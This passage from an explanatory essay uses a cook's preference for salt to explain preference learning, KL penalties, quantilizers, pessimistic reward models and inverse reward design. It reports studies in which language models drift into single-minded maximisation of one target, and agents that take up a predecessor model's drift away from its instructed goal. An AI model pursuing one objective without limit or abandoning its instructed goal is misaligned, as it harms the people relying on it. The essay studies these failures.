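To get the third column, the program multiplies each curve's old probability by the chance in the second column, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Level 7 is a better test than level 5 because the curves differ more there. If the cook had rejected level 5 once, the probability of cook B's curve would have risen only to 35 per cent.

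Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses the same calculation to search for the best soup. A simple version works like this:

1. Start with a large collection of possible curves and give each a probability.
2. Draw two curves at random, favouring the more probable ones.
3. Find the salt level at which each curve is highest, and serve the cook those two soups.
4. Update the probabilities with the cook's choice.
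5. Repeat until the draws keep leading to nearly the same soup.

At the start, many of the curves rise all the way, so the program soon serves the saltiest soup allowed. If the cook rejects it, those curves become unlikely and later draws move towards 3.5. The designer has to set an upper limit on the salt and include curves with peaks in the collection.

Language model developers more often use iterated preference collection. They train a policy, ask people to compare its new answers, refit the reward model and train again. This can reveal overshooting only after it has begun, and the first evidence can be weak. Cook B likes salt levels 3 and 4 equally, so if a program adds one level at a time, the step that passes the peak produces a tie. On the next step, the cook prefers the less salty soup only 62 per cent of the time.

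Asking requires somebody to try things that may be bad. A spoonful of salty soup does no harm, but few developers would want to find the best amount of flattery by giving people far too much of it for a month. The cook also can't taste what salt does to blood pressure, so this method wouldn't reveal that tradeoff however salty the soups were.

### Where should the next pair go?

The program needs fewer tastings if it assumes that the cook has an ideal point and always picks the closer soup. With one feature, each choice shows which side of the pair's midpoint the ideal is on. The first three soups show that the ideal is above 2.5, and if the cook prefers level 3 to level 7, it is also below 5. The program can then choose a pair whose midpoint is 3.75 and halve the remaining range. Seven such answers shrink a range to 1/128 of its width, while random midpoints would require about 250 answers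 to do the same.

With several features, the midpoint becomes a flat boundary. The cook prefers soup p to soup q when the ideal point x satisfies

(p − q) · x > (|p|² − |q|²) / 2

Massimino and Davenport prove that with randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons needed is nearly proportional to the number of features divided by the error allowed. Halving the error takes about twice as many comparisons. The items must be spread out by the right amount. If they are too far apart, many of the boundaries miss the region where the ideal could be, just as a choice between levels 20 and 40 would show only that the cook's ideal is below 30. Massimino and Davenport save many comparisons by repeatedly adjusting the centre and spread of the items as the answers come in.

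Real cooks make mistakes, which changes which pair is best. With cook B's curve, the difference in utility between two soups is

(ideal − midpoint) × gap between the soups / 2

Suppose the program is testing whether the ideal is above 3.25. If it served levels 3 and 3.5, B would choose the saltier one only 52 per cent of the time, and detecting that preference would take about 8,000 tastings. Levels 1.25 and 5.25 have the same midpoint but are eight times as far apart. B would choose the saltier of these 62 per cent of the time, which would take about 130 tastings to detect.

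But the wider pair depends more on the assumption that too much salt is as bad as too little. Suppose another cook also has an ideal of 3.5 but loses utility twice as fast above it as below it. This cook gets a utility of −1.27 from level 1.25 and −1.53 from level 5.25, and so prefers the blander soup. The program would wrongly place the ideal below 3.25.

The ordinary distance also treats every feature as equally important and ignores how features combine. A cook may care more about salt than thickness, and may want more salt in a thicker soup. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, learn the ideal point u together with a table of weights M, so that

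distance² = (x − u)ᵀ M (x − u)

The diagonal entries of M show how much each feature matters, and the off-diagonal entries show how pairs of features interact. Xu and Davenport prove that if M is known, the ideal can be identified only when every combination of features matters at least slightly. If the cook doesn't care about thickness, no comparison will reveal an ideal thickness, but the program doesn't need one.

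The extra flexibility requires more data because there are more numbers to learn. With two features there are five, three in M and two for the ideal. Ten features need 65, and a hundred need 5,150. Both methods also assume that the features and each item's position on them are already known, which is reasonable for salt but much less so for the qualities of an essay.

### Do ideal points improve reward models?

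*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) learns the items' positions by passing a large model's internal representation of each item through a small neural network. The network is trained so that an item's distance from a person's ideal point predicts that person's choices. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. Once PAL has learned the prototypes, it needs only a few comparisons from a new person to estimate their weights.

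The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly. The first two rows use real choices between AI-generated images, and the third uses choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Test | PAL | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, version 1 | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| Pick-a-Pic, version 2, without images from version 1's training data | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Reddit summaries, people seen in training | 59.7% | 61.7% |
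| Pick-a-Filter | 95.2% | 75.4% |

The image tests compared PAL with PickScore, a conventional reward model made by retraining much of a model with about a billion parameters. PAL roughly matched it by training a two-layer network on one consumer graphics card, which took much less compute. The summary tests compared PAL with a method that was already personalised and used a 6-billion-parameter model.

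PAL's large gain on Pick-a-Filter comes mostly from handling disagreement between users, and has little to do with peaks. Chen and colleagues made this dataset by adding colour filters to the images and giving two groups of simulated users different favourite colours. PAL could satisfy both groups because it had more than one prototype, whereas a model that assumed everyone had the same preference could not, whatever the shape of its curve. The real image data contained little disagreement of this kind. People who judged the same pair in the Pick-a-Pic training set agreed 94 per cent of the time.

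PAL's best version compares angles, not ordinary distances. It scales every vector to the same length, so an answer can point exactly at the ideal but can't go past it in the same direction. This doesn't guarantee protection against excess, because the network learns how to turn salt into an angle, and it may learn that every extra gram brings the soup closer to the ideal. A conventional neural reward model can also learn a peak if the training data contain one. None of these tests used outputs that training had pushed to extremes, so they don't show whether PAL would detect excess sooner than a conventional model.

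Later work on language models has also studied differences between people. In the PRISM-X trial, people rated a model that adapted to each user slightly above one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. It is useful to know whose ideal to aim for, but a personalised model still has to be shown answers that go past that ideal.

### Staying close to what is known

If nobody can taste the saltier soups, the program can limit how far it goes. The most common limit in language model training is the KL penalty. Suppose the program's starting policy picks salt levels from a bell curve centred on level 2, with a standard deviation of half a level, and is scored by cook A's straight line. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is the same bell curve moved up by 0.25/β levels.

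| Penalty weight β | Average salt level | Cook B's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 2 | −0.63 |
| 0.25 | 3 | −0.13 |
| 0.17 | 3.5 | −0.06 |
| 0.125 | 4 | −0.13 |
| 0.05 | 7 | −3.13 |

The right weight for cook B is about 0.17, but the program can't calculate it without the location of B's peak. The same weight would be bad for cook A, whose average utility equals the average salt level and would double if β fell to 0.05. Scaling the divergence budget with the number of comparisons doesn't help, because more tastings of the first three soups wouldn't reveal the peak.

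A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the penalty with a cutoff. It ranks everything the starting policy might do by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from those options at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the starting policy. With q at 10 per cent, the soups average level 2.9. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the starting policy, so if that policy makes a dangerous soup once in a thousand attempts, the quantilizer makes one at most once in a hundred. The KL penalty doesn't limit individual options this way, because it limits only an average.

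This guarantee holds even if the score is wrong, but it depends on the starting policy being fairly safe, and it weakens as the program keeps a smaller top fraction. To reach an average of level 4.5, the program would have to keep only the top one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow harm to become a million times more likely. If cook A wanted level 7, a quantilizer with a useful guarantee would never provide it.

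Both rules restrict how far the policy moves, whichever direction it takes. A pessimistic learner restricts it only where its predictions are uncertain. It keeps several reward functions that fit the data and judges each option by the worst of them, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Here are the four possible curves again, with their gains over level 3:

| Salt level | Average gain | Worst gain |
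|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −0.12 | −3.00 |

Of these levels, a program that maximised the average would choose 5, and one that maximised the worst case would choose 3.5. The cautious choice is ideal for cook B. But if utility rises by 0.5 a level, stopping at 3.5 gives up 1.75 of the 2 units available at level 7.

Pessimism works only if at least one of the reward functions predicts the harm. If the program had fitted four straight lines, all four would rise at level 7, and the worst-case reward would still increase with more salt. Neural networks trained on the same comparisons can also agree in this way, so their agreement about an unusual answer doesn't prove that the answer is good.

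Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a way to look for the missing candidates. It treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the true one. A candidate is more probable if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores well under that candidate in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, the designer tests a robot's reward only on maps without lava. Any value for lava would have worked equally well on those maps, so a robot that meets lava for the first time should be uncertain about its value and, if it plans cautiously, go round it.

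In the same way, a score of five points for each per cent of salt was sensible for a designer who was thinking of soups between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. It picks the saltiest of those soups, but so would a score that peaks at 0.7 per cent. The program should therefore treat the score as evidence about those soups and remain uncertain about a soup with 1.2 per cent. This requires information about which soups the designer had in mind. The robot would also go round a harmless new surface, even if it was a useful shortcut.

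A cautious program can recover some of the benefit it gives up by asking the cook to compare more examples. Suppose the cook tastes levels 3 and 7 three times and picks level 7 each time. Cook B's curve then has a probability of about one in ten thousand. If the program drops that curve, the worst one remaining is the plateau, on which extra salt does no harm, so even a pessimistic program can go on to level 7.

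### Telling a system how much is enough

Someone who already knows that the cook likes 0.7 per cent salt can tell the system, but the system still has to keep to that target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep to a target over many steps. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024 that are now several generations old, for 10 trials of 100 steps each on every task.

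In one task, the model had to keep two internal measures near a target of 100. At every step it chose how much to consume for each, which raised that measure, while random changes moved both up or down. The model could not lower a measure itself, so it had to consume more when one was too low and wait when one was too high. It received both levels and a reward that fell when either was too far from its target.

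In another task, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goals. More was always better for each goal, but each extra unit was worth less than the one before. The best strategy was to keep the totals about equal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran this task with and without a sentence recommending balance in the instructions.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one measure to keep on target. With two measures or two goals, they often started well and then began to pursue one while neglecting the other. Four of the published trials ended like this:

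| Task | Model | Trouble began | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | step 8 | one measure 10,978 above its target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | step 42 | one measure 227 above its target |
| Two goals, no hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | step 3 | totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two goals, with hint | GPT-4o mini | step 2 | totals of 125 and 1,105 |

The diner's taste for vegetables and broth followed the formula √(a × b), which gives the Claude trial a score of 407. An even split of the same total would score 615. The hint about balance made failures less common but didn't eliminate them.

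These trials are illustrations, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates. Some trials stayed on track to the end. In a separate post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the problem. If a model put everything into the first goal in half the trials and everything into the second in the other half, the average would look perfectly balanced. That is a good reason not to rely on average totals, but they could still have counted how many trials failed.

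### Did the models want more, or repeat a pattern?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. One is that the models fall back on unlimited maximisation, which the two describe as the default assumption in reinforcement learning. Another is that the models copy the pattern of their own recent actions, all of which remain in the text they read at each step.

The published trials give the second explanation considerable support. In the worst one, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it was still adding five at a time when it passed 300. In the trial with the hint, its choices ran 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, 0 and 10. Both look like continuations of a number sequence. In the trial that ended 227 above target, the model's consumption near the end fell by one at each step, from 10 to 3. A system trying to have more would have had no reason to consume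 less, and one aiming for the target would have stopped consuming.

If a model has learned that more is better, it needs different training, but if it is copying its own history, hiding that history might be enough. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, suggests testing a model that sees only the current state, which is all it needs to choose correctly in these tasks. The plan also includes an automatic detector that would measure how often and when models switch to single-minded behaviour, across different models and instructions.

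*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models on a different task, and its results also suggest that history matters. Language model agents traded stocks in a simulation with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted its behaviour. This suggests that a model that can follow an instruction on its own may stop following it after reading a long record of another model ignoring it. Since the goal was to maximise profit, the experiment doesn't show whether the models could keep two quantities within a range.

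### Should systems aim for enough by default?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models on rewards that have diminishing returns or a target range for each objective. They suspect that developers usually rely on weighted sums, like the one that filled the diner's bowl with vegetables. They did not train a model with either kind of reward, so this remains a hypothesis, and the number sequences are a reason to doubt that the shape of the reward was the main cause. Diminishing returns also don't help preserve a quality that the reward leaves out.

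A target range goes further by penalising excess. The main objection is that someone has to know the target. If a designer sets it at 0.5 per cent salt, cook B loses a quarter of a unit at every meal, and cook A loses everything that more salt would have added. A wrong target is usually less dangerous than unlimited maximisation, since the program stops. But it can stay in the wrong place indefinitely, because a system penalised for leaving its range has no incentive to test whether the range is wrong.

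The way a system measures misses can also create new priorities. Suppose the program looks after eleven pots, and the penalty for each is the square of its distance from the target. If a customer tips salt into one pot and leaves it 10 levels too high, its penalty is 100. The other ten pots, each 3 levels off, have a combined penalty of 90. The program would work on the ruined pot first, even if the other ten were easier to rescue and fed more people.

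Limiting the salt does not limit the effort a program puts into getting the amount right. A program rewarded for the probability that the soup contains 0.7 per cent salt is still maximising its certainty, which it can always raise slightly by taking another measurement or buying a better salt meter. Designers would need to limit the resources it uses as well.

A single range also ignores how often something happens. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on repeated behaviour that take time into account. It starts with an office worker who needs five paperclips. If each extra clip is worth less than the one before by a fixed amount, the total value peaks at five clips and returns to zero at about ten. Beyond that, the clips are worse than having none. An AI system should aim for the peak and never go past the point where the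 total returns to zero.

Both points move if there is time between repetitions. A second slice of pizza is worth more two hours after the first than two minutes after it. Henry and colleagues model this by giving each action a short positive effect followed by a longer, weaker negative effect. If the action is repeated too quickly, the negative effects add up before they fade. This model could represent how people tired of a friendly chatbot over twenty sessions, which a fixed level of friendliness can't.

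The system would keep a database of how quickly the benefits and costs of known behaviours rise and fade. For a new behaviour, it would use the numbers from similar ones to calculate a safe limit. Henry and colleagues present this as a solution to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns all matter into paperclips, and it would work if the numbers were right. When the database contains nothing similar, the system would ask people to supply the numbers, but they may know no more about the new behaviour than the cook knew about a 1.4 per cent soup before tasting it.
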